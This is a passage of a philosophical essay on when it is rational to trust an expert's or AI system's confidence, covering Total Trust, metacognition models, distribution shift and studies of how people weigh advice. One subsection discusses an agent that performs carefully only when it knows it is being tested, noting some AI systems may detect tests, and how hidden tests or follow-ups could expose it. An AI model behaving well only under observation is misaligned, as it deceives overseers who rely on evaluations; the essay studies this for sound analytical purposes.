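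Value allows experts to doubt themselves. Suppose again that H is undecided about a tumour, but that the expert's probability will be 90% if there is one and 20% if there isn't. H would hand over the decision, because either way the expert's probability will be closer to the truth than her own 50%. Yet she doesn't satisfy Reflection, because if she learned that the expert's probability was 90%, she would be certain of a tumour rather than 90% sure.

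Their central theorem says that Value is equivalent to a principle they call Total Trust, at least when there are finitely many possibilities:

E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

E_π(X) is H's estimate of X, and E(X) is the expert's. If H learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, her own estimate should be at least t too, and the same goes for at most t. Her estimate has to be on the same side of t as the expert's, but the two don't have to be equal.

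Kevin Dorst had earlier suggested a weaker principle, which applied only to the probabilities of propositions. He conjectured that it was equivalent to Value, but the 2021 paper gives a counterexample with three possibilities, to which H assigns probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. An option pays 29 in the first, −3 in the second and −13 in the third. The expert would recommend the option under every probability function it might have, but H expects to lose 0.26 by taking it. She satisfies the weaker principle and still shouldn't let the expert choose. To let an expert choose for her, H has to trust its estimates of quantities, such as her likely gains and losses, as well as its probabilities on every yes-or-no question.

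Both miscalibrated agents violate Total Trust. When the overconfident agent says it is at least 90% sure that its answer is correct, H should be only 88% sure. When the underconfident agent says it is less than 80% sure, H should be 83.5% sure. In both cases, H's confidence should be on the opposite side of the threshold from the agent's, and for each agent there is a decision that H would rather make without it. The overconfident agent improved her choices when the penalty for a wrong answer was 4, but Value requires an expert to be at least as good as H whatever the stakes.

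These examples concern a single question, and most real deference is limited in this way. A patient defers to Reid about scans but not about what to do with her savings. Dorst and colleagues show that for a single question, Total Trust is more lenient than Reflection, even if the expert has no doubts about itself. Suppose a doctor reads scans in four equally likely cases. In one there is a tumour, in another there isn't, and she is certain of the truth in both. In the other two she says 60%, but only one of them has a tumour. She is slightly miscalibrated, because her 60% should be 50%. But there is a tumour in two of the three cases where she says 60% or more, and in one of the three where she says 60% or less. The patient can therefore totally trust her about tumours without believing her exact figure. Dorst and colleagues conjecture that Total Trust and Value are also equivalent for a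 single question, but have proved only that Value implies Total Trust.

They do prove, even for single quantities, that H totally trusts an expert's estimate if and only if she expects it to be at least as accurate as her own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. One such measure for probabilities is the average squared distance from the truth. If H assigns 84.1% to every answer from the well-calibrated first-order agent, this error is about 0.133. If she uses the agent's own confidence instead, it falls to 0.112. Muntean's idea that confidence improves accuracy seems to be true in this sense. Using A's confidence makes H's estimates of whether A's answers are correct more accurate, though it doesn't make the answers themselves more accurate.

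The theory also limits how an expert can doubt herself and still be totally trusted. Dorst and colleagues compare what Reid would think if she learned that she was the expert to a hunch, before any self-doubt. Her actual probabilities must be an average of this hunch and the probabilities of the other experts she thinks might be right instead, with anything from none to all of the weight on the hunch. If her hunch is 95% for a tumour and the only alternative expert says 60%, her own figure must lie between 60% and 95%, inclusive. If anxiety led her to say 40%, nobody could totally trust her. When every candidate meets this condition, H can totally trust the expert as long as H's own probabilities are an average of the candidates' probabilities.

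Doubts can also lean too far in one direction. In another example from the paper, there are three possible diagnoses, and which doctor is the expert depends on which diagnosis is correct. The first doctor gives the three diagnoses 50%, 25% and 25%, and the third gives them 25%, 25% and 50%. The second doctor gives her own diagnosis 50%. If she gives the first diagnosis about 31% and the third 19%, H can totally trust the expert, whoever it is. If she gives them 37.5% and 12.5%, nobody can. Her doubts about herself can't justify favouring the first diagnosis over the third by three to one, because neither of the doctors she might be deferring to favours it by more than two to one.

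Reflection requires an expert to have no doubts about its own expertise, while New Reflection hardly restricts such doubts. Total Trust requires the expert to move its opinions towards those of others who may know better, but only as far as their opinions warrant. This requirement is more specific than Muntean's demand that a trustee question its own model, and it explains why more self-doubt is not always better.

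It still doesn't follow that an expert needs metacognition. Dorst and colleagues point out that if we value an expert, then whenever it is certain of something, it must also be certain that the expert is certain of it. In a person, this would be modest self-knowledge. But they apply the same condition to objective chances and bodies of evidence, which don't monitor anything. Their theorems restrict the pattern of an expert's probabilities but leave open what kind of process produces it.

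## Is behaviour enough, or must the trustor know the internal process?

The hospital gains from Reid's marks only because it knows how often she is right when she makes a mark and when she doesn't. According to the inspection condition, the hospital can't learn this from her behaviour without also having evidence about her internal processes.

### Three bodies of evidence

Besides A's task record, H may have evidence from A's wider behaviour, meaning anything else she can observe from outside, such as its statements of confidence and responses to tests. Direct evidence about mechanism comes from observing what happens between the question and the answer, for example by recording from a doctor's brain, tracking the doctor's eyes during the reading of a scan, or studying a program's code. Eye movements are also behaviour, so the boundary isn't sharp.

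The task record reveals almost nothing about mechanism. A doctor who is right 84% of the time could fit any of the three models of confidence. Wider behaviour is more informative. Fleming and Daw list three findings and the models that can reproduce them:

| Finding | First-order | Post-decisional | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer evidence raises confidence in correct answers and lowers it in errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
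| The agent sometimes concludes that it has probably made an error | No | Yes | Yes |
| Giving an answer changes the agent's confidence | No | No | Yes |

If Reid's scans have two possible answers, her marks already count against the first-order model. To distinguish between the other two models, her head of department could ask for her confidence before she answers on half of the scans and after she answers on the rest, with the same viewing time for both. If Reid picked out her errors better when asked afterwards, that would favour the second-order model. The head would then have learned something about how Reid's mind is organised from her behaviour alone.

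Two agents with different internal processes can be equally accurate and detect about the same share of their errors. Under the second-order equations, an agent whose decision and confidence variables are equally noisy and have a correlation of 0.6 detects about 30% of its errors. So does an agent whose confidence variable is independent of its decision variable but about 45% noisier. Both are right 84% of the time. Counting detected errors wouldn't distinguish them, though the full distribution of their confidence might.

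Internal recordings can be just as ambiguous, so someone who records from inside an agent still needs a theory of what the recordings mean. Adam Kepecs and colleagues found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex whose firing follows the pattern in the top row of the table. This finding doesn't rule out the first-order model, even though that model's internal variable, taken by itself, has no such pattern. Fleming and Daw point out that the researchers could compare the firing only with the strength of the stimulus, since they didn't know the animal's decision variable. A first-order agent measured that way shows the pattern too.

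### The case for behaviour

The best-known argument that H can do without internal evidence comes from reliabilism. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) presents Alvin Goldman's version, in which a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made your good espresso today and you still have the machine tomorrow, you are more likely to get another good espresso than if an unreliable machine had made today's by luck. You benefit from this whether or not you know how the machine works.

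Edward Craig reached a similar view in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990) by asking what people need from informants. They need someone who is likely to be right, and they must be able to recognise that person before they know the answer themselves. A good informant must therefore have some detectable property that goes with being right on the question. A traveller asking the way in a strange town can usually rely on a postman's uniform, without knowing how postmen remember streets. The absence of a mark on Reid's reports is such a property, and it distinguishes her good answers individually.

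Neither argument shows that the task record is sufficient. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, quote Goldman's requirement that a reliable process also produce true beliefs "in relevant counterfactual situations". Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs, which is more than a record of having given them. An espresso machine may have a perfect record because its owner has only used one kind of bean, and that record doesn't show how well it would work with others.

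Durán and Formanek apply reliabilism to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, together with validation, which compares its results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether different models agree. For example, Ajelli and colleagues compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individual people and the other of whole populations and the movement between them. The third is the history of successful and unsuccessful simulations, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak on its own.

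Durán and Formanek depart from Goldman on one point by expecting a scientist to have reasons for thinking that a process, such as a verification procedure, is reliable. Goldman's reliabilism requires the process to be reliable but doesn't require the believer to know that it is. Rational trust also requires such reasons, since the visitor who happened to trust the one honest villager had no good reason to. But this requirement leads to a chain of reasons much like Kornblith's regress, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends.

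Their view, computational reliabilism, also leaves more room for internal evidence than it first appears to. Somebody has to examine a program to verify it. Durán describes his evidence as external to the algorithm, but that evidence includes how people specified, coded and maintained it. He mainly rejects the idea that users must trace how each output came about. Similarly, a patient might trust Reid partly because of how her medical school trained her, without knowing how she reached today's diagnosis.

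Dorsch and Deroy come closer to saying that behaviour is enough. They think current AI systems can't be trustworthy, because trustworthiness requires doing the right thing for the right reasons. They think we should ask for reliability instead. Their main case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses hundreds of items of data to score calls about child mistreatment. The score predicts how likely welfare services are to become involved in the long term. An investigation is mandatory above a certain score, and a human screener decides in all other cases. Dorsch and Deroy want the tool to give a second score for the reliability of the first. A screener could then treat a score of 18 out of 20 differently if the tool's confidence in it was 20% rather than 80%.

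They think an agent needs something like self-monitoring to be reliable. On their view, reliability is consistent competence. To stay competent, an agent has to take in its own decisions, compare them with a model of its performance, evaluate the result, and use the evaluation to correct itself. They call this an analogue of procedural metacognition, in which an agent regulates itself through feedback signals without needing explicit thoughts about its own thinking. So they accept something like the possession condition but not the inspection condition.

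The requirement that a trusted agent monitor itself seems too strong. Goldman's espresso machine is reliable without monitoring anything, as long as its owner keeps the beans and the water the same. An agent needs to monitor itself when conditions change and nobody else will notice.

One of the scores they propose is also unsuitable. The F1-score combines precision, the share of positive diagnoses that are right, with recall, the share of actual positives that the system finds:

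F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1-score is one number for a whole set of cases. If tumours and healthy scans are equally common and a doctor is equally accurate on both, an accuracy of 84% gives an F1-score of 0.84, so Reid, Cole and Lund would all get the same score. A screener who saw the F1-score beside every case would be no better off than a patient whose doctor writes "84%" on every report. Dorsch and Deroy also mention the probabilities that methods such as logistic regression calculate for each case, which fit their argument much better.

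The general argument for behaviour doesn't depend on the choice of score:

1. Whether H should rely on A in a given case depends on what she could gain or lose and on her probability that A is right.
2. If H knows how often A is right when it gives this report in cases like this one, she should use that frequency as her probability.
3. Learning how A produces its reports could change her probability only by showing that the present case isn't like the others.
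4. So if H really knows how A's reports relate to the truth in the present case, knowledge of A's mechanism adds nothing.

This argument concerns A's mechanism in general. H could still benefit from seeing A's internal state in a particular case if A's report leaves something out. Suppose the first-order agent with 84% accuracy says only whether it is at least 80% sure, and H gains 1 from a right answer and loses 9 from a wrong one. If she relies on it whenever it says it is sure, her expected gain is 0.21 per case. If she could see the internal variable, she could rely on A only when the variable implied at least a 90% chance of being right, and her expected gain would be 0.30. But A could give her the same advantage by stating its exact confidence, so she has a reason to ask for fuller reports before she tries to look inside.

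### When conditions change

The argument is sound, but H can seldom be sure how A's reports relate to the truth in the present case. She usually has a record from other cases, which may differ in ways that matter.

Cole is about to move to a hospital with a different scanner, and his record fits two hypotheses equally well. One is that he recognises tumours by their outline, which would look the same on any scanner. The other is that he has learned, without realising it, to respond to slightly darker edges in the image, caused by a special setting that technicians at his old hospital used for patients they were worried about. If he uses the outline, he should still be right 84% of the time. If he uses the edges, he will be right only 50% of the time, assuming that tumours and healthy scans are equally common. H starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 50%.

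1. H expects Cole's accuracy at the new hospital to be 0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 50% = 67%.
2. If she gains 1 from a right answer and loses 4 from a wrong one, relying on Cole pays only above 80%. At 67%, she expects to lose 0.65 per case.
3. An eye tracker then shows that Cole studies the outlines and hardly looks at the edges. H judges this result nine times as likely if he uses the outline.
4. Her probability that he uses the outline rises to 90%, and his expected accuracy to 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 50% = 80.6%.
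5. She now expects to gain 0.03 per case by relying on him.

Another thousand scans from the old hospital wouldn't have distinguished the two hypotheses, because both predict the same results there. Evidence about mechanism made it rational to rely on Cole, but only barely.

If the new hospital can supply a few scans from the new machine whose answers H already knows, a morning spent testing Cole on them would be as good as the eye tracker. Each correct answer is 1.68 times as likely if he uses the outline as if he doesn't (0.84 / 0.50), and each error is about a third as likely. Relying on him is worthwhile once the odds that he uses the outline reach 7.5 to 1. Four correct answers in a row would bring the odds to 8 to 1, and seven out of eight would bring them to 12 to 1.

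The inspection condition is therefore too strong as a general rule. H needs reason to think that A's past performance will carry over to the present case, and evidence about A's internal process is one source of such reasons. That evidence is hardest to replace when H can't test A in the new conditions beforehand, perhaps because they are rare, a single failure would be disastrous, or nobody will ever find out whether A was right.

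The same goes for A's confidence. If Reid has only been marking blurred scans, H can't assume her marks will mean as much on scans from a sharper scanner.

Sometimes a trustor has no relevant record. Durán describes how a team led by Peter Richardson used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, to find existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, then a new disease. The system picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. A graph of its data linked the drug to proteins that help the virus enter cells and to others involved in immune signalling. Other candidate drugs affected only some of these. The graph gave the researchers a reason to take the suggestion seriously, largely because it let them assess the biology themselves. When an explanation lets H check the answer, she has less need to trust A.

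Durán's example of a misleading record is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort about 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. The area under its ROC curve was 0.954, so it ranked a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that it hadn't merely memorised the photographs. Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing that someone is a criminal because of their facial traits, however accurate the network is. Looking inside the network wouldn't help either, since that would only reveal the functions that produced the verdict.

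He is probably right that inspection couldn't justify trusting this network, but it might give us a reason not to. If the network turned out to respond to some trace of where each photograph came from, we would know not to use it on other photographs. Durán allows that defenders of explainable AI could make a similar argument.

Even if H knew A's mechanism completely, H would also need to know about the cases A will face. About four in ten of the photographs showed people who were wanted by the police or had convictions. If the network correctly classified 90% of the criminals and 90% of the non-criminals, about 85% of the people it labelled criminals would be criminals. In a population where only one person in 100 is a criminal, the figure would be about 8%, even though the network worked in the same way.

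In 2021, Alon Jacovi and colleagues distinguished two ways of trusting an AI system. Intrinsic trust rests on the system's reasoning process, when people can follow it and it agrees with how they would reason. Extrinsic trust rests on the system's behaviour, for example in a well-designed evaluation. In these terms, the inspection condition implies that extrinsic trust is never rational by itself, which is hard to believe of a well-tested system that stays within the conditions of its tests. But intrinsic trust has a weakness too, because a process can agree with human reasoning and still be inaccurate. Cole's attention to outlines reassures H because outlines look the same on the new scanner. A method's value to her depends on how well it carries over to that scanner, however strange or familiar the method is.

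### Whether people get an easier test

People trust others even though they rarely know how others reach their decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that we hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because we overestimate how transparent human decisions can be. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in two premises: opaque AI decision makers are at least as transparent as human ones, and if that is so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Young (2022) reports a related suggestion by the psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that we demand explanations from algorithms, but not from judges, recruiters and doctors, because we wrongly believe that we understand how people decide.

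The inspection condition has a serious problem because it implies that most patients' trust in their doctors is irrational, even when they chose those doctors carefully.

But the argument's second premise is doubtful. Two agents can be equally opaque while H has much better reasons to expect one of them to perform well in new conditions. Perhaps the hospital has seen many radiologists change scanners, and 95% stayed as accurate as before. H can then start with a 95% probability that Cole uses something like the outline. She expects him to be right 82.3% of the time, which is above her 80% threshold, so she can rely on him without inspecting or testing anything. She has no such experience with a new kind of program and may have to start much nearer 50%, so she needs more evidence about the program to reach the same threshold.

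Humans don't have this advantage simply because they are human. A program that had already moved between hundreds of hospitals might deserve the better starting point, and a doctor with very unusual training might not. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard under which algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. The difference between Cole and the new program follows from a single standard, so it doesn't depend on whether they are right.

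### A lookup table and a doctor who knows when she is watched

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds sensible conversations without thinking. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever a person types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and gives the next line. Block concluded that the machine isn't intelligent, and that intelligence therefore depends on how an agent produces its behaviour.

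A similar machine could store every possible scan with a diagnosis and a confidence figure. Its figures might separate right answers from wrong ones as well as Reid's marks do, even though the machine monitors nothing. The figures would express the doubts of the doctors who compiled the table, just as Cole's reports once expressed his assistant's doubts. A trustor who knew that the table was complete, and how good its compilers were, would have good reason to rely on it. Perhaps she would be trusting the compilers rather than the machine, but the machine's lack of metacognition wouldn't make a wrong diagnosis any more likely.

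Even without knowing how the machine worked, she could learn more from its behaviour than Block's example suggests, because no real machine could hold a complete table. A tiny scan of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30. If a machine does well on scans that nobody could have stored in advance, it must be calculating something. A machine with a partial table would have to guess on any scan the table didn't include, so its errors on a few new scans would reveal the table.

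Testing a doctor on new scans won't reveal whether she behaves well only when someone is watching. Suppose she reads carefully and is right 84% of the time when she knows that someone will check her work, but otherwise guesses. She knows that someone will check every test H openly sets her, so she reads those scans carefully and does as well as an honest doctor would. H could test her for years without learning which kind of doctor she is.

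H can hide the tests. If the doctor never recognises them, an honest doctor would need eight or nine tests on average to move the odds in her favour from even to 7.5 to 1. But a dishonest doctor who recognises nine hidden tests in ten will be right on 80.6% of them, very close to an honest doctor's 84%, so H would need about 500 tests to reach the same odds. Following up her ordinary cases would be better. If the hospital later learns which of its patients had tumours, and the doctor can't predict which cases it will follow up, her guesses will worsen her record.

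If H can neither hide the tests nor follow up the ordinary cases, she needs evidence about the doctor's mechanism or motives. The inspection condition is most plausible for agents like this one, which may include AI systems that can tell when they are being tested. But evidence of metacognition wouldn't settle whether to trust the doctor, because she may know exactly which of her answers are guesses and keep quiet about it. She lacks the commitment that Hawley requires for trust, and she could judge her own accuracy very well without it.

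### What people can report about their own thinking

H could ask A how it works. Dorsch and Deroy want systems to explain their scores, for example by reporting that the reliability score would drop to 20% if a parent had no recent charges for substance abuse. Such an explanation is itself behaviour, though it is supposed to describe the mechanism. People are often wrong when they explain themselves in this way.

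In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned its position, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that position had mattered. In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. Sometimes they used sleight of hand to give people the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch, and some explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had.

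Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people have no direct access to their own judgements and decisions, and instead interpret themselves with the same ability they use to interpret others. This view fits well with the second-order model.

These findings count more against relying on an agent's explanations than against relying on its confidence. Biopsy results can show that Reid's marks are useful, whatever she believes about how she makes them, but they can't show H whether an explanation is correct. H can sometimes test an explanation by changing the thing it mentions. If Cole says that he goes by the outline, she can cover the edges of the scans and see whether he does as well as before. The result is better evidence about his mechanism than his own account, although it is still only behavioural evidence.

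People's explanations may also be more accurate in ordinary work than in these experiments. The shoppers had to explain a choice between identical items, so there was no good reason for the choice. A doctor who learned explicit criteria and applies them one at a time can probably say which ones led to her diagnosis.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, notes that researchers' thinking isn't fully transparent even to themselves. Scientific communities reduce the risk by expecting scientists to document their work, so that other experts can check it if necessary. Before giving a diagnosis, Reid could similarly record what she saw in each scan. Her notes might still misdescribe her thinking, but a colleague could check whether the scan showed the features she recorded.

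### Checking and trusting

On Baier's account, trust has to involve a risk of betrayal, and the more H checks what A does, the smaller that risk becomes. But some checking seems compatible with trust. Koskinen describes a widely accepted view that modern science needs trust because scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, and often lack the expertise to try. Scientific communities also control this trust through training and peer review. Even these controls depend on trust, since an editor has to trust the reviewers to read a paper honestly and carefully.

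What the trustor checks, and when, probably matters. A hospital that studies how Reid reads scans and then lets her work unsupervised still depends on her in every later case, and she could still let it down. If it checked every step of each reading, it would hardly depend on her at all, because a trustor who could check every step of a diagnosis could have made it herself. The parent in Carter's babysitter example can leave the hidden camera off and still get evidence about the babysitter beforehand, from an interview and references.

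H doesn't have to inspect the process herself. As Koskinen reconstructs the usual view, scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves their trust. Reid's patients are in a similar position if they can trust a head of department who has studied her marks. Koskinen argues that this arrangement fails for many AI applications, because nobody can fully grasp how they reach their results. H can still rely on such a system in the conditions that its tests cover. Outside those conditions, she may have to decide without good evidence about its mechanism, whether her own or someone else's.

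## How well people judge and use another agent's confidence

A hospital that has compared Reid's marks with biopsy results knows how far it can rely on the marks. Most trustors never make such a comparison. When someone says "I'm fairly sure", they have to decide on the spot how much weight to give it. If people do this badly, even good metacognition in a trustee will be of little use to them.

### Pairs who share their confidence

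In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) studied how well two people can pool what they see. In each trial, each member of a pair decided alone which of two brief displays contained a striped patch with higher contrast, a task like the one in Fleming's 2010 experiment. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

The researchers described each person's ability by a slope, s, which is steeper the better the person notices small differences in contrast. It is inversely proportional to σ, the noise in that person's perception. They then worked out how good a pair could be, depending on what its members tell each other:

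| What the partners share | Best slope the pair can reach |
|---|---|
| Only their choices, with a coin toss when they disagree | (s₁ + s₂) / 2 |
| Only their choices, but feedback teaches them whom to follow | the larger of s₁ and s₂ |
| Their confidence | (s₁ + s₂) / √2 |
| The contrast each perceived and how noisy it was | √(s₁² + s₂²) |

In the confidence model, a person's confidence depends on the ratio of the contrast difference she perceives to her noise. The partners add their two ratios, counting evidence for one display as positive and for the other as negative, and choose whichever display the total favours. A real difference of C adds C/σ₁ + C/σ₂ to the total. The noise in each ratio is independent and has a standard deviation of 1, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of √2. Dividing the signal by the noise gives the formula in the table.

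The pair does better than its better member if:

(s_min + s_max) / √2 > s_max

Dividing by s_max and rearranging gives s_min / s_max > √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

Suppose Reid discusses equally difficult scans with a colleague in this way, and that alone she is right on 84% of them. If the colleague's slope is 0.7 times hers, he is right on 76%. The pair's slope is then 1.7/√2 (about 1.20) times Reid's, and together they are right on 89%. If his slope is 0.2 times hers, he is right on 58%. The pair's slope is then 0.85 times Reid's, and together they are right on 80%, so Reid should read these scans alone. With a colleague who is right on 66%, the pair does as well as Reid alone.

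The weaker colleague does harm even if he is honest and well calibrated over all the scans he reads. If he feels 90% sure but Reid sees almost nothing, the signs of disease are probably faint, and his confidence then means little. Partners who knew each other's noise levels could allow for this, as in the last row of the table, and would never do worse than the better of them alone. The limit also disappears if every scan is equally hard, as in Fleming and Daw's models. A calibrated probability then already accounts for the doctor's noise, and two doctors with independent errors can combine their probabilities without losing information.

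The confidence model fitted the experimental results well. In the first experiment, 15 pairs with fairly similar slopes did better than their better members. In the second, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added noise to one person's display, to both or to neither, changing the arrangement from trial to trial. Pairs still gained when the noise was equal. When it was unequal, they did not reliably gain, and most of those with a slope ratio below 0.4 did worse than their better member. They also did worse than they could have done by sharing both contrast and noise, though Bahrami and colleagues admit that the pairs may have shared both and used them badly. Because the noise changed without warning, nobody could learn who was the weaker partner on a given trial, whereas a hospital can usually learn which of its doctors are weaker.

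In two further experiments, the researchers tested talking and feedback separately. Fourteen pairs learned the right answer after every trial but could tell each other only their choices, and they performed no better than the better member of each pair. Eleven pairs could talk but never learned the right answers, and they outperformed their better members.

This last result seems to be a problem for the knowledge condition, because people gained from a partner's confidence without any record showing that it was informative. But each of them presumably knew that feeling sure tends to go with being right, and that the partner was another person doing the same task. These are reasonable grounds for trusting someone much like oneself, though they can mislead, as the unequal pairs show.

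### A witness caught in an error

Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes two experiments by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues on how people respond to evidence about a speaker's confidence. In one, 48 students read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted being uncertain, and in half the versions the witness got a time wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the confident witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one.

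In the other experiment, 103 participants judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They believed the confident witness until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. They then found the unconfident witness more credible. In its abstract, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) attributes these results to inferences people make about a source's calibration.

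A reversal like this can be rational. Suppose one witness says she is 99% sure and another says she is 70% sure. For each witness, a juror thinks there is a 90% chance that her stated confidence is accurate and a 10% chance that she is right only half the time, however sure she says she is.

1. Before any error, the juror should expect the confident witness to be right 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 50% = 94% of the time, and the hesitant one 68%.
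2. Each witness then makes a mistake. If the confident witness's figure is accurate, this had a probability of only 1%, compared with 50% if it is worthless. The probability that her figure is accurate falls from 90% to 15%.
3. If the hesitant witness's figure is accurate, her mistake had a probability of 30%. The probability that her figure is accurate falls only to 84%.
4. The juror should now expect the confident witness to be right 57% of the time and the hesitant one 67%.

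Jarrett reports one finding that fits this calculation less well. A prosecution witness who was uncertain and made a mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as one who was confident and made no mistakes. On the figures above, the confident witness should have been much more persuasive. But the experiment had only 48 students spread over four versions, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

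"Calibration" in this research means being confident when right and unconfident when wrong, which is closer to what this account has called metacognitive sensitivity. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes a later experiment that tested it more directly. Adults heard from two witnesses who were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when she was right. When both then made further statements confidently, the adults believed the one whose confidence had matched her accuracy. Because the witnesses had the same task record, the adults' choice was similar to the one between Reid and Cole.

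*Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports four experiments on how children and adults judge witnesses. Children of five and six used confidence and accuracy, but only the adults used the relation between them. The children preferred the witness who was always confident, and so did adults who had to do a second task at the same time. Tracking the relation between confidence and accuracy apparently takes effort, and a patient who has just heard a frightening diagnosis may have little to spare.

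### When no errors are visible

Jurors in these experiments learned of the errors without having to look for them. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney suggest that people without other information assume confidence is a valid sign of being right. This resembles Baier's default presumption of goodwill.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested how far people rely on this presumption. In their first study, 184 people estimated strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, received advice from fictional advisers, and could then revise their estimates. Confident advisers were 95% sure on average and unconfident ones 30% sure. For the first five photographs, accurate advisers always named the correct ten-pound range, while inaccurate ones were two to four ranges away. Participants learned the true weight each time. Accurate advisers gained from showing confidence,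 but confident advisers who were wrong got low credibility ratings.

In the second study, feedback on the advisers' accuracy was either unavailable or cost money. Confident advisers were now influential whether or not they were accurate. The more confident an adviser was, the less interested participants were in buying data about the adviser's past performance.

Checking a confident adviser less makes sense if her confidence is justified. If she is right 95% of the time, checking her record will seldom change what you do. But an overconfident adviser sounds the same, so people are least inclined to check when checking would help them most. A trustor with a lot to lose should probably decide whether to check before hearing how sure the adviser is.

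### Attributing confidence to machines

Often a trustee doesn't state its confidence, and people infer it from how the trustee behaves. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on such inferences, each with 52 to 113 participants after exclusions. In most of them, participants watched another agent choose which of two noisy images contained a striped patch, then rated how confident the agent seemed from 0 to 100. Participants believed the agent was either another person or a machine, but the researchers generated both agents' choices and response times in the same way.

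People judged others' confidence quite well in some ways. They attributed more confidence to fast answers and to correct ones. When the task was easier, they attributed more confidence to correct answers but not to wrong ones, which roughly matches how people's own confidence behaves. Among the 113 people in the first experiment, those who were better at judging their own answers were no better at picking up these cues in others (r = −0.06). This doesn't support the idea that judging oneself and judging others are a single skill, but measures of individual skill are too unreliable for one such result to be strong evidence.

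They also attributed more confidence to machines:

| Experiment | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, with human-like response times | 54 | 46 |
| Robot, with fast and regular response times | 64 | 52 |
| "Computer algorithm", same task | 57 | 48 |
| "Computer algorithm", comparing countries' populations | 63 | 59 |

The gap shrank but didn't disappear as people watched the agents. There was no overall difference when the agents had to name the emotion a face showed, perhaps because people don't expect machines to do this better than humans.

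Their last experiment tested whether beliefs about accuracy cause the effect. Participants first watched one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. The researchers then made both equally accurate, at about 65%, without telling them. Participants still attributed more confidence to the algorithm that had been better before (59 versus 55). So prior beliefs have an effect, but it is smaller than the gap between machines and people in the image tasks. Either participants' ordinary beliefs about machines are stronger than any they could form in 44 trials, or something else also contributes.

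It is reasonable to expect the more accurate of two agents to be more confident, but it is a mistake to keep expecting this after watching them behave alike. Response speed is also a risky cue to confidence. Hesitation is a sign of doubt in people, but a program's response time may depend mostly on its design and hardware.

In a separate experiment, people made a choice and could then change it after seeing an adviser's. They switched more often when the adviser was an algorithm than when it was a person. Colombatto and Fleming think this fits the other results, but these participants didn't rate the adviser's confidence, so they may have switched just because they thought the algorithm was more accurate.

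### How far people move towards a machine's advice

When the answer is a quantity, researchers can measure how much weight people give to advice. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, use the standard measure:

Weight of advice = (B − A) / (R − A)

The weight a person gives to a recommendation is how far they move towards it from their first estimate, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who goes from 40 to 50 after a recommendation of 60 has given it a weight of 0.5. Studies typically find an average weight of about 0.3, so on average people favour their own judgement. The average can mislead, though, because Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found weights clustering at 0, 0.5 and 1, so people sometimes ignored advice, sometimes moved halfway towards it and sometimes adopted it entirely.

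Love and colleagues asked 89 people to estimate what proportion of a display was blue or orange. Participants then saw a machine's recommendation, estimated again, and learned the true proportion. The experiment tested whether people would doubt themselves or the machine when the recommendation was far from their own estimate. Some did one or the other, but a simple averaging model described people's behaviour best.

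Ignoring the distance isn't necessarily a mistake. A large disagreement shows that someone is badly wrong but not who. If the person's and the machine's errors are independent of each other and follow bell curves centred on zero, the best weight for the recommendation is σ_A² / (σ_A² + σ_R²), where σ_A and σ_R are the typical sizes of the person's and the machine's errors. This weight doesn't depend on the distance. Distance would matter if one of them were usually accurate but occasionally made huge mistakes.

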